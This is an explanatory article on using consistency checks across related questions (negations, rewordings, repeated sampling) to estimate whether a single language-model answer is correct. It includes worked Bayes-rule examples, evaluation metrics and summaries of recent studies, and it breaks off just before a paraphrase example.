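# Using Consistency Across Related Questions to Tell Whether a Single AI Answer Is Correct

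## What passing or failing a consistency check says about one answer

A consistency check tests whether a language model's answers to logically related questions can all be true together. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write as fluently when they are wrong as when they are right. Often nobody has an answer key, either because the question is new or because finding the answer would take more work than asking the model. A consistency check doesn't need an answer key. Whoever runs it asks the same model one or more related questions and compares the replies, because the correct answer to the original question determines, or at least limits, the correct answer to a related one. Software testers used this method before chatbots existed. They call it metamorphic testing and use it on programs whose correct output they cannot work out by hand, running the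 program on several inputs that are related in a known way and checking whether the outputs are related as expected.

The correct answer to "Was 1900 a leap year?" is no, because the Gregorian calendar drops the leap day in century years that are not divisible by 400. To check an AI's answer, one can ask the opposite (was it an ordinary year of 365 days?), reword the question (did the calendar for 1900 have a 29 February?) or ask a sub-question (how many days did February 1900 have?). The answer passes a check when the related answers fit with it, and fails when they conflict. Correct and incorrect answers can each pass or fail, so there are four possible outcomes.

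| Question | Right, passes | Wrong, fails | Right, fails | Wrong, passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was 1900 a leap year? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Was 1900 an ordinary year of 365 days? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Did the calendar for 1900 have a 29 February? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| How many days did February 1900 have? | 28 | 28 | 29 | 29 |

A model that calls 1900 a leap year and then gives February 28 days has made at least one mistake, and a reader can see this without knowing anything about the year 1900. The conflict does not reveal where the mistake lies. With "yes" and "28 days" it lies in the original answer. With "no" and "29 days" it lies in the sub-question, and the original answer is correct although it failed the check. (For a yes/no question and its exact opposite, a conflict means that exactly one of the two answers is wrong.)

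Agreement between answers doesn't prove that any of them is correct. A model that applies the rule "every fourth year is a leap year" will answer yes, no, yes and 29. These four false answers are consistent because they all follow from the same false rule.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives a general framework for these checks. If certain inputs stand in a relation P, the true answers must stand in a relation Q. A single set of such inputs on which the model's outputs break Q shows that the model is wrong somewhere, but proving that it never breaks Q is hard for most properties. In the paper's example about the 2026 football World Cup, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the tournament must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. A lower figure shows, years before the tournament, that at least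 one of the two forecasts is wrong, but not which one.

A failed consistency check can reveal an error even when the system is far stronger than its examiner. When Fluri and colleagues rotated or mirrored chess positions in ways that cannot affect the game, the superhuman engine Leela Chess Zero sometimes changed its estimate of a player's winning chances by up to 69%. Large changes were rare, with the evaluation shifting by more than 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 in about 0.09% of 200,000 random positions. The evaluation may still have been wrong on positions where it did not change.

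### How far a pass or a fail moves the odds

A user with one answer in hand wants to know how likely it is to be right, and for that three numbers suffice. Call *a* the model's accuracy on questions of this sort, *s* the rate at which its correct answers pass the check, and *w* the rate at which its wrong answers pass. Bayes' rule gives

P(correct given pass) = a·s / (a·s + (1−a)·w)

The numerator counts answers that are right and pass, and the denominator adds those that are wrong and pass. For an answer that fails, 1−s replaces s and 1−w replaces w.

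Suppose a model answers 100 questions with accuracy a = 0.8, and its correct answers pass the check at a rate of s = 0.9. Of its 80 correct answers, 72 pass and 8 fail. If wrong answers pass at a rate of w = 0.3, then 6 of the 20 wrong answers pass and 14 fail. A passing answer is right in 72 cases out of 78, or 92%, and a failing one in 8 out of 22, or 36%. If w is 0.8 instead, 16 wrong answers pass and 4 fail, so a passing answer is right 82% of the time and a failing one 67%. The user already knew that the model was right 80% of the time, so a pass adds only two points, and discarding the failing answers removes two correct answers for every wrong one.

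A pass multiplies the odds that an answer is right by s/w, and a fail multiplies them by (1−s)/(1−w), where s is the rate at which right answers pass and w is the rate at which wrong answers pass. If w equals s, the check provides no evidence, and if w exceeds s, a pass lowers the odds that the answer is right. Because s is usually high for a capable model, the check's usefulness depends mainly on w.

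Estimating w requires a sample of questions with known answers, because the check's results alone don't determine it. In the first example, 78 out of 100 answers pass, but a useless check that passes both right and wrong answers at a rate of 78% would give the same total.

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, have such a sample for two recent models, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They took 800 finance questions, most of them multiple-choice items from professional exams, and made three variants of each question for each of up to ten kinds of change, including rewording, translation, negation and reordering the options. They then scored how far the model's answers to the original and the variants agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1, and set the passing threshold at 0.8. On multiple-choice questions, all four answers must agree to pass, because by their formula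 one differing answer lowers the score to about 0.59. Of the 21,156 correct answers, 19,579 passed, as did 1,213 of the 2,014 wrong ones. So a is about 91%, s about 93% and w about 60%. Of the answers that passed, 94% were right, compared with 66% of those that failed.

The check cut the error rate among accepted answers by about a third, but it still accepted three in five wrong answers. These counts pool ten kinds of variant and several set-ups over the same 800 questions, so a mistake that recurs across variants or set-ups can be counted many times, and the exact value of w should not be applied to another subject.

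### Repeating the question without changing it

Many studies of "consistency" put the same question to the model many times instead of asking related questions. Researchers set the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, above zero and measure the share of samples that give the same answer. This share is the resampling agreement, which most papers call self-consistency. If 17 of 20 samples give the answer "no, 1900 was not a leap year", the resampling agreement is 85%.

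This number measures how strongly the model favours one reply to one wording. A wrong reply that the model strongly favours appears in nearly every sample, and resampling doesn't check it by another method, such as counting the days of February. A related question changes the input, so it can reveal conflicts that repetition cannot. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used deterministic decoding, under which a model should return the same reply to the same wording every time, so resampling would have revealed nothing. Yet rewording the questions changed whether the answer was correct on up to 23% of them, depending on the model and the benchmark.

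The same formula applies to resampling agreement once there is a threshold for a pass. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected 50 samples per question from 53 members of a graduate course, who ran OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4.1 models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. With the full GPT-4.1, the most common answer was right 48% of the time. Agreement reached 0.8 in 77% of cases, and the answer was right in 52% of those, which puts w at about 0.7. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini, prompted to reason step by step, was right 58% of the time overall and 72% of the time when its samples agreed, which puts w near 0.4.

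Ding's follow-up on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, is small (48 questions, ten samples each), but its result is in the same direction as the one for the full GPT-4.1. The check passed 88% of answers, and 36% of those were wrong, compared with 42% of all answers.

### The measures in use

Papers on error detection seldom report s and w. Most of the measures they report instead can be explained using the 100 answers from the worked example.

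A failed check can flag an answer as probably wrong. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that are flagged. With w = 0.3, the check flags 22 answers, of which 14 are wrong, so precision is 64%. The model gave 20 wrong answers in all, so recall is 70%.

A system can also withhold the answers that fail the check. Coverage is the share of questions it still answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Here the system answers 78 of 100 questions and gets 6 wrong, so its coverage is 78% and its selective risk is 7.7%. If it answered all 100, its error rate would be 20%.

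Some checks, such as resampling agreement, give a score instead of a verdict. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that such a score ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1. Suppose three correct answers have agreement scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.8 and 0.4. Five of the six pairs of a correct and a wrong answer are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. For a pass-or-fail check, the AUROC is (1 + s − w)/2, where s is the share of correct answers that pass and w is the share of wrong answers that pass. This doesn't depend on the model's accuracy, so the same AUROC can go with very different selective risks (the share of passing answers that are wrong). At s = 0.9 and w = 0.3, selective risk is 7.7% for a model that is right 80% of the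 time and 25% for one that is right half the time.

| Measure | a = 0.8, s = 0.9, w = 0.3 | a = 0.8, s = 0.9, w = 0.8 | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right after a pass | 92% | 82% | 94% |
| Right after a fail | 36% | 67% | 66% |
| Precision of the flag | 64% | 33% | 34% |
| Recall of the flag | 70% | 20% | 40% |
| Coverage | 78% | 88% | 90% |
| Selective risk | 7.7% | 18% | 5.8% |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

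The last column, computed from Zhang and colleagues' counts, shows why one measure is not enough. Its selective risk of 5.8% is lower than the 7.7% in the worked example, but the models were already right 91% of the time without the check. The check detects errors less well than the one with w = 0.3, since two-thirds of its flags are false alarms and it misses 60% of the mistakes.

Calibration error measures whether a score can be read as a probability. It is calculated by grouping answers by score, taking the gap between average score and actual accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose 60 of 100 answers have resampling agreement around 0.9, and 45 of them (75%) are right. The gap is 15 points. If the other 40 have agreement around 0.5 and 20 are right, their gap is zero, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15, or 0.09. On the GPQA questions, Ding found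 a calibration error of 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.22 for GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step reasoning. Calibration error can be large even when the ranking is good, since a score that is always 20 points too high still puts the answers in the right order. It also depends on the question format. With four options, the most common answer among many samples must have a share of at least a quarter, even if the model guesses at random.

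All of these numbers also depend on which wrong answers are in the test. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sorted the mistakes of several 2024 models by whether the model had repeated the same mistake in all of 15 samples. It then tested a standard detector that measures how much the meaning varies among repeated samples. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the detector's AUROC was 0.88 on wrong answers that varied between samples and 0.46, slightly worse than a coin toss, on those that never varied. This follows in part from how the errors were sorted, since a detector that looks for variation cannot catch mistakes selected for having none, but it does mean that a published AUROC depends partly on the mixture of errors in the test set.

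### Why results about models do not carry over to answers

Much of the evidence that consistency is a sign of correctness comes from comparing models. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025), the models that judged more syllogisms correctly were also more consistent when the content of the syllogisms changed, with a correlation of 0.877. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), forecasting systems that broke fewer logical rules tended to have better accuracy scores once the events had happened. Results like these can help someone choose a model, particularly when the correct answers won't be known for a year, but they don't establish whether a single answer from that model is correct.

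More consistent models can be more accurate even when passing a consistency check is no evidence that a particular answer is right. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and passes a check 95% of the time, whether its answer is right or wrong. Another is right 60% of the time and passes 70% of the time, again whether right or wrong. The first model is both more accurate and more consistent, but for either model, a pass doesn't change the probability that the answer is right. The same problem affects comparisons between benchmarks. Models are more consistent and more often right on easy questions, and this can be true even if consistency doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones within either the easy or the hard set. Drawing conclusions about individual answers from these group differences is an example of the ecological fallacy.

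More consistent models are not always more accurate. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models, most of them from 2024, on five rewordings of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions. Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.79. Among smaller models it was −0.51, so the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate. Lunardi and colleagues found this negative correlation hard to explain in full, but their accuracy figures suggest a cause. Four of the weakest models have identical accuracy, to two decimals, on all six benchmarks, always between 22% and 27%, as one would expect if they picked the same option number for nearly every question. A model that always did this would pass every rewording check whether its answer was right or wrong, so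 s = w = 1.

Results on clinical questions were similar. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), Gemma 2 was the most consistent model across prompt styles (0.845 to 0.888) and the least accurate (33.0% to 43.5%). For repeated samples, *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) found that the correlation across models fell from 70% at a temperature of 0.3 to 8% at 0.7. A correlation that changes this much with one sampling setting is a poor basis for trusting any particular answer. The lack of a trend across models doesn't prove that consistency is useless, though, because Gemma 2's wrong answers could still vary more than its right ones.

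Testing whether consistency can identify a correct single answer requires comparing right and wrong answers from the same model. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) does this for resampling, in which a model answers the same question several times. On all eight datasets tested, correct replies were on average more similar to the model's other replies to the same question than wrong ones were. The researchers warn that they can't tell much from this average about how useful the method is, because it has to work question by question, so they also scored individual replies by their similarity to the rest. These scores separated correct replies from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.85, depending on the task, for models that are now several generations old.

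How well the signal works also varies between models on the same task. *CancerGUIDE* (2025), a study of cancer treatment guidelines, measured the correlation between agreement over repeated runs and accuracy. On one of the study's two accuracy scores, the correlation was 0.925 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, 0.477 for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and −0.647 for DeepSeek-R1, meaning that DeepSeek-R1's accuracy tended to be lower when its runs agreed more.

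Averages can also make a model look steadier than it is. If a new wording turns ten of a model's right answers wrong and ten of its wrong answers right, its accuracy stays the same although twenty answers have changed. In experiments by Faghih and colleagues, overall accuracy usually moved by 0 to 5 points, while the answers to up to 23% of the questions changed between right and wrong.

### Contradictions that the check itself creates

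A consistency check assumes that the correct answers to the two questions are related in the way the tester expects. Suppose the tester replaces "Was 1900 a leap year?" with "Did people in Russia write the date 29 February 1900?" The correct answer to the new question is yes, because Russia still used the Julian calendar, which has a leap day every fourth year without exception. A model that answers no to the original and yes to the rewording has answered both correctly, but a program that compares the two answers will report a contradiction.

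Most rewording errors are more ordinary than this. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) had native speakers check machine-written paraphrases, with instructions to reject any that flipped a negation, changed a number or name, shifted the tense, changed the modality (such as "must" to "may"), reversed a comparison, or swapped subject and object. Language models usually write the rewordings, and they make such errors often enough to matter. In *SPENCE* (2026), annotators read 300 machine-written versions of database questions and judged a little over 85% of them equivalent to the original.

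Stricter filtering leaves fewer rewordings that change the question. Faghih and colleagues discarded near-copies, had a language model judge whether each rewording asked for exactly the same information, and then kept only the pairs in which a second program found that each version implied the other. When people checked roughly 1,250 of the remaining pairs, they agreed that 92% to 98% asked the same thing, depending on the dataset.

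Related questions that accidentally change the original meaning make a failed check weaker evidence that an answer is wrong. In the earlier example of 100 answers with w = 0.3, suppose 15% of the related questions have changed meaning and each of these produces a conflict. A passing answer is still right 92% of the time, because the faulty questions remove the same proportion of right and wrong answers from the passing group. But the check now flags 34 answers instead of 22, and the share of flagged answers that are wrong falls from 64% to 44%. Requiring agreement across several rewordings makes the problem worse. If each rewording independently has an 8% chance of being faulty, a set of five has a 34% chance of containing at least one faulty rewording. With a 2% chance for each, the figure is 10%.

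A related question can also be too loose. A model will answer yes to "Did February 1900 have fewer than 31 days?" whether it believes the month had 28 days or 29, so every answer passes and w is 1. Both faults are easy to find, because a tester can judge whether one question bears on another without knowing the answer to either. By reading thirty of the reported contradictions, a tester can soon see how many of them are real.

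## Asking the question and its negation

The negation check asks the same model a question and its opposite, then tests whether the two answers are opposite. The answers to most related questions only narrow down the answer to the original, but the answer to an exact negation determines it, because if the correct answer to one is yes, the correct answer to the other is no. Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, write the requirement as LLM(¬q) = ¬LLM(q), where q is a claim, ¬q is its negation, and LLM(q) is the model's verdict, 1 for true and 0 for false.

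To check a model's answer to "Was 1900 a leap year?", the tester asks the same model the negation, for example "Is it false that 1900 was a leap year?", in a new conversation with the same instructions and settings. A "yes" to the negation counts as a "no" to the original question, and a "no" counts as a "yes". The original answer passes if it matches this converted answer and fails otherwise.

| Answer format | Original answer | Answer to the negation that passes |
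|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Yes | No |
| | No | Yes |
| True, false or unknown | True | False |
| | False | True |
| | Unknown | Unknown |
| Probability | p | 1 − p, within a set tolerance |

The new conversation matters because a model that can see both questions can make its answers match without knowing any more about the subject. Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to write out the opposite of a forecasting question and then answer both together. The share of pairs whose probabilities added up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2 fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But on another test, where GPT-4 forecast reworded versions of one question, the share of large disagreements rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. The prompt improved GPT-4's score on the negation check without making its forecasts more consistent in general.

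### What a pass is worth

When a yes/no question is paired with its negation, the correct answer to one is yes and the correct answer to the other is no. A model that gives both the same answer fails the pair, with one answer right and one wrong, so accuracy on failed pairs is always 50%. A tester can use this to set limits on the model's overall accuracy without an answer key. If 30 of 100 pairs fail, at least 30 of the 200 answers are wrong. The answers in the other 70 pairs could all be right or all be wrong, so overall accuracy lies between 15% and 85%.

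A pair that passes is right twice or wrong twice. Suppose the model answers each of the two questions correctly with probability *a*, and that its errors on them are independent. Both answers are right with probability a² and both are wrong with probability (1−a)², so

P(correct given pass) = a² / (a² + (1−a)²)

| Accuracy *a* | Pairs that pass | Passing answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 82% | 99% |
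| 0.8 | 68% | 94% |
| 0.6 | 52% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 58% | 16% |

If a model's accuracy is below one half, a pass is evidence that its answer is wrong. A tester can't tell this from the pass rate alone, since a model with an accuracy of 0.3 passes more often than one with an accuracy of 0.6.

The model may also handle the negated wording worse than the original. If it answers the original correctly with probability *a* and the negation with probability *b*, and the errors are still independent, a right original answer passes with probability *b* and a wrong one with probability 1−*b*. With *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.6, the original answer is right 86% of the time when it passes and 73% of the time when it fails. Exactly one answer in each failed pair is right, and it is more often the original because the model does worse on the negation.

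Independence is a generous assumption, because the two questions draw on the same knowledge. A model that applies the rule "every fourth year is a leap year" will call 1900 a leap year and deny that this is false. Let *e* be the share of pairs in which both answers are wrong, and let *a* again be the accuracy on each question. Both answers are then right in a share 2a − 1 + e of pairs, and

P(correct given pass) = (2a − 1 + e) / (2a − 1 + 2e)

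At a = 0.8, independent errors give e = 0.04, and a passing answer is right 94% of the time, as in the table. If the model gets both answers wrong in 12% of pairs, that falls to 86%. If every wrong answer comes with a wrong answer to the negation, e is 0.2 and every pair passes, so a passing answer is right 80% of the time, the same as without the check.

A model may also rarely get both questions in a pair wrong. For example, a model that leans towards "yes" tends to be wrong on the question whose answer is no and right on the other. If the model with 80% accuracy never gets both wrong, every answer that passes is right, but 40 pairs in 100 fail. In those pairs, 20 of the original answers are wrong and 20 are right, so the check catches every mistake but also rejects 20 correct answers. The tester can't tell these cases apart from the pass rate alone, which equals 2a − 1 + 2e, because both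 *a* and *e* are unknown.

### Asking the model to verify a claim and then to refute it

Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, ran a variant of the check on single claims, each made up of a question and a proposed answer. One prompt told the model to finish with "verified" or "cannot verify", and a separate prompt told it to finish with "refuted" or "cannot refute". The system counted a claim as true if the model verified it and could not refute it, and as false if the model refuted it and could not verify it. If the model did both or neither, the system abstained.

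The test used 400 claims from the science questions of GPQA and 400 from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Equal numbers of claims had right and wrong proposed answers. Six models from 2024 and 2025 judged the claims, and a plain true-or-false prompt served as the baseline. The score is macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each of the two verdicts and averages the results.

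| Claims and models | Macro-F1, one true-or-false question | Macro-F1, verify and refute | Coverage, verify and refute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, large models | 0.633 | 0.699 | 59% |
| GPQA, small models | 0.559 | 0.608 | 50% |
| SimpleQA, large models | 0.657 | 0.736 | 58% |
| SimpleQA, small models | 0.570 | 0.624 | 50% |

On average, macro-F1 rose by 0.062 and coverage fell by 46 points, while token use roughly doubled. The two F1 columns describe different sets of claims, because the baseline judged all of them and the check was scored only on those it didn't abstain from. The gain therefore shows that the accepted claims were easier to get right, not that asking twice improved any verdict. A score from the model's own confidence might have picked out the easier half for less money.

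The gain is also smaller than the formula for independent errors predicts. At an accuracy of 0.63, an answer that passes the check should be right about 75% of the time, while the large models' macro-F1 on GPQA was 0.70. This comparison is rough because F1 and accuracy are different measures. But either the models made some of the same mistakes on both prompts, or they verify and refute less accurately than they answer a plain true-or-false question.

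Most abstentions occurred because the models contradicted themselves. They both verified and refuted about 30% of the claims, and could do neither for 11% to 20%. The proportions varied by developer. On SimpleQA, with prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the GPT models contradicted themselves on 59% of claims and almost never failed to reach a verdict. The Claude models contradicted themselves on about 20% and reached no verdict on about 30%. A high abstention rate can therefore reflect how readily a model agrees to whatever a prompt asks, as well as what it doesn't know.

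### Questions with a third answer

Some questions can have "unknown" as the correct answer. For example, a set of premises may prove a conclusion, prove its negation, or prove neither. Negating the conclusion swaps true and false but leaves unknown unchanged.

When "unknown" is allowed as a third answer, a failed pair contains at least one wrong answer and may contain two. For example, if a model calls both a conclusion and its negation true but the premises leave the matter open, both answers are wrong. Accuracy over failed pairs is therefore at most one half. Passing also becomes easier, since a model that answers "unknown" to every question always passes.

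Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering*, built a system based on this rule and tested it with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 204 items from FOLIO, a benchmark of logical inferences. They used the benchmark's formal-logic version, so they could negate a conclusion by putting "NOT:" in front of it and defining the marker in the prompt. The system keeps the original answer if the pair follows the rule and at least one of the two answers is true or false. It treats two unknowns as unresolved, so a model can't pass the check by answering "unknown" to both questions.

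In the other cases, the system repeats any question the model answered "unknown", and the model must name the missing premise to keep that answer. If only one side then has a definite answer, the system uses it to determine the other. If both are still unknown, the system asks for a yes or no on whether the premises entail the conclusion, then on whether they entail its negation. If the model has called both sides true or both false, the system uses a further prompt to choose between them. The whole procedure averaged between four and five calls per item.

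| | GPT-5.2, one call | GPT-5.2, with negation | Claude Sonnet 4.5, one call | Claude Sonnet 4.5, with negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.7% | 68.1% | 42.2% | 49.0% |
| Items answered true or false | 42.6% | 46.1% | 24.5% | 41.2% |
| Accuracy on those items | 79.3% | 83.0% | 60.0% | 61.9% |
| Decidable items called unknown | 41.5% | 36.3% | 72.6% | 53.3% |
| Undecidable items called true or false | 8 | 8 | 13 | 21 |

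GPT-5.2 gained nine correct answers and Claude gained 14, and the 95% confidence intervals for both gains exclude zero. The gains come mostly from items that a model had answered "unknown" although the premises determined the answer. However, Claude also wrongly gave definite answers to eight more of the 69 undecidable items.

These figures are benchmark averages taken after the system had repaired its conflicts, so they don't measure the accuracy of the pairs that were consistent from the start. Both models answered without writing out their reasoning, which is probably part of why Claude answered "unknown" on three-quarters of the items when called once. Huang and colleagues did not compare their system with sampling the original question four or five times, so part of the gain might come from extra calls of any kind.

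### Forecasts and their opposites

When the model gives probabilities, the check is whether P(A) + P(not A) = 1. A model that gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 70% chance has in effect given the event two probabilities, 50% and 30%. These differ by 20 percentage points, so at least one of them is off by 10 points or more.

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues ran the check on 175 pairs of questions about events from 2025 onwards. The average gap was 0.34 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.10 for GPT-4, and the gap exceeded 0.2 in 52.6% and 10.9% of pairs respectively. Nobody could yet check the forecasts against outcomes, so the experiment measured only consistency.

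A plain gap counts a move from 1% to 11% the same as a move from 50% to 60%, although the first is a much bigger change of opinion. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* replaces the gap with a measure based on arbitrage, which means a set of trades that makes money however things turn out. The forecaster acts as a bookmaker who offers its probabilities as prices, and a trader may move each price. If an event happens, a trader who moved its price from *x* to *y* earns log *y* − log *x*, which is a loss if *y* is lower.

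Suppose the forecaster gives A a probability of 0.5 and "not A" a probability of 0.6. The trader moves the prices to 0.45 and 0.55, which add up to 1. If A happens, the trader loses about 0.106 on the first price and gains about 0.117 on the second. If A doesn't happen, the gain is about 0.096 on the first and the loss about 0.086 on the second. Either way the profit is about 0.01. The largest profit that the trader can guarantee is the size of the inconsistency. For a forecast *p* of A and *q* of "not A" it is

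V = −2 log( √(p(1−q)) + √((1−p)q) )

V is zero when p + q = 1. For the pair 0.5 and 0.6, V is 0.01, which the researchers set as the threshold for failing. The sum of 0.89 and 0.01 is also 0.1 away from 1, but V for that pair is about 0.057, more than five times as large.

By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the check on 58% of pairs built from prediction-market questions and 52% of pairs built from news articles. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. On the market questions, negation violations and the Brier score had a correlation of 0.60, so forecasters that contradicted themselves more tended to be less accurate. On the news questions, the correlation was −0.36, so the less consistent forecasters tended to be more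 accurate.

Both figures come from comparing whole forecasting systems, not single forecasts. Other rules ranked the systems better, notably the one for conditional probabilities (0.92 and 0.71).

Answers can also become more consistent without becoming more accurate. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes every negation check. The researchers built a version of GPT-4o mini that adjusted its forecasts for each question and its negation to make them more consistent. The adjustment improved consistency under negation but did not reliably improve accuracy.

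### When the model misreads the negation

This method assumes that the model understands the negated question. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, tested eight models on pairs such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5.

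In a negation check, each of these repeats would count against a correct answer. They were also more common when the model was more confident in its original answer. Yoon and colleagues traced this to how the models process the word "not". The word weakens the original answer and promotes another of the same type, such as another city, but it doesn't always weaken a strongly supported answer enough to overturn it. If confident answers are more often right, these failures mainly affect the answers most likely to be correct. The rates come from open questions, though, and may differ for yes/no pairs.

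A model's preference for one reply also causes false alarms. Song, Yu and Yoon (2024), in *Large Language Models are Skeptics*, gave older models a text and a statement of the form "The answer to this question is yes", and then the same statement with "no". Judging either statement takes the same knowledge, but the models rejected true statements more often than they accepted false ones. GPT-4 rejected 26% of true statements and accepted 18% of false ones. ChatGPT, for example, rejected both the statement that quartz could be useful to humans if plants died off and the statement that it could not.

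A tester can measure this preference without knowing any correct answers. In each pair, the correct answer is yes to one question and no to the other. The share of pairs where the model answers yes to both, minus the share where it answers no to both, equals its accuracy on the yes questions minus its accuracy on the no questions. Pairs with both answers right or both wrong affect the two accuracies equally and cancel out. If the model answers yes to both questions in 25 of 100 pairs and no to both in 5, it is 20 percentage points more accurate when the correct answer is yes, and much of its failure rate reflects a habit of agreeing.

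Such habits remain common. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked 29 models whether conclusions with words like "probably" and "might" followed from a premise. They scored each model by its accuracy on questions whose answer was yes or its accuracy on questions whose answer was no, whichever was lower. Only 9 of the 29 scored above 50%, the level expected from random guessing. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 57% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 64%. The researchers turned off written reasoning wherever they could, so these models may do better with it on.

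The form of the negation made an even larger difference. Across all models, 52.3% of answers were correct when questions began "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that", compared with 33.6% when the same questions used "not correct" and "not valid". Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, and it answered yes to 84.5% of the "not" questions, compared with 23.5% of the others. "Is it not correct that he might be at the party?" can be a rhetorical question that invites agreement, so a yes may mean that he might indeed be there. If so, the model understood the question in an ordinary way and the tester misread its answer.

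Suppose that a model answers 80% of the original questions correctly, matches Sonnet's accuracy on the negated ones, and makes independent errors. If the negated questions use "incorrect" and "invalid", an answer that passes the check is right 94% of the time. If they use "not correct" and "not valid", a passing answer is right 46% of the time and a failing one 95% of the time, so passing is evidence against the answer.

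### Wording the negation

The negation has to be exact, and the model has to interpret it as the tester does. Several common ways of writing a negation fail to meet one of these conditions.

| Original question | Faulty negation | What goes wrong | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will over half of the US Senate be women in 2035? | Will less than half be women? | If exactly half are women, both answers are no | Will half or less of the Senate be women? |
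| Does this drug raise blood pressure? | Does it lower blood pressure? | The drug may do neither | Is it false that this drug raises blood pressure? |
| Is Da Nang the capital of Vietnam? | Is Hue the capital of Vietnam? | Neither city is | Is it false that Da Nang is the capital of Vietnam? |
| Is it true that the conclusion follows? | Does the conclusion not follow? | A yes can mean that it follows | Is it false that the conclusion follows? |
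| What is the capital of Spain? | What is not the capital of Spain? | Any other city is a correct answer | Is Madrid the capital? Is it false that Madrid is the capital? |

Ghosh and colleagues produce a false claim by swapping one name for another, such as replacing Hanoi with a place in Iran in a claim about the capital of Vietnam. This works because they know from a database which of the two claims is true. Without that knowledge, answering no to both claims may be correct. Answering yes to both may also be correct if the claim is that a film won a certain award, since a different film wins each year.

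Among the wordings that Hasan and colleagues compared, "Is it true that" and "Is it false that" are the safest general pair, with 71.0% and 58.4% correct answers. "Does it follow that" got 67.7%, but "Does it not follow that" got only 29.2%. Even the best pair shows a drop of almost 13 points, so wording reduces the problem without removing it. Where the subject has a natural opposite, the tester can avoid negative words by asking whether 1900 had 365 days instead of whether it was not a leap year. Asking for the answer as a full sentence also helps, because "no" may be read two ways, unlike "1900 was not a leap year."

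Automatically generated negations need checking. Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues (2025), in *Negation*, used a program that negates English sentences by rule and corrected its mistakes by hand. The program turned "There is no one running" into "There isn't no one running", and "has yet to play anyone" into "doesn't have yet to play anyone" instead of "has played someone". *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* used a language model to write negations and a second call to reject any pair whose conditions for yes and no were not true opposites. This check matters for forecasts because if the negation changes the deadline, both events can happen.

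Model size matters too. Vrabcová and colleagues gave models from 2024 a text and two statements that differed only in a negation, one of which followed from the text. Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters gave the two statements opposite labels in 49% to 81% of cases, depending on the language and the source of the texts. The version with 70 billion parameters did so in 79% to 95%. A small model will therefore fail many negation checks for reasons unrelated to the subject.

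Kim, Koo and Lim (2025), in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, separate misreading from missing knowledge by studying negated questions whose positive version the model answers correctly. Before relying on a negation check, a tester can do the same with 50 questions that have known answers and that the model gets right, asking the negation of each in the wording planned for the real test. If the model gets 10 of the negations wrong, the check passes about 80% of right answers with that wording, and another wording that produces only 3 errors is the better choice. This trial measures how often the check rejects right answers, not how often it accepts wrong ones.

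## Asking the same question in other words

In a paraphrase check, the tester asks the same question in other words and sees whether the answer stays the same. The rewording doesn't need the word "not", so it avoids the misreadings that spoil many negation checks. The check also works on questions that have no opposite, such as "What was the capital of Brazil in 1950?" But a conflict is less informative, because a failed negation pair always contains one right answer, whereas a model that names different cities for two wordings of the Brazil question may be wrong both times.

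### From five rewordings to a score

The tester writes several rewordings, or has a language model write them, and throws out any that change the question. The model then answers each remaining version in a new conversation. The tester groups replies that mean the same thing and measures how much they agree. Suppose five rewordings of the Brazil question are left, and the model replies as follows.

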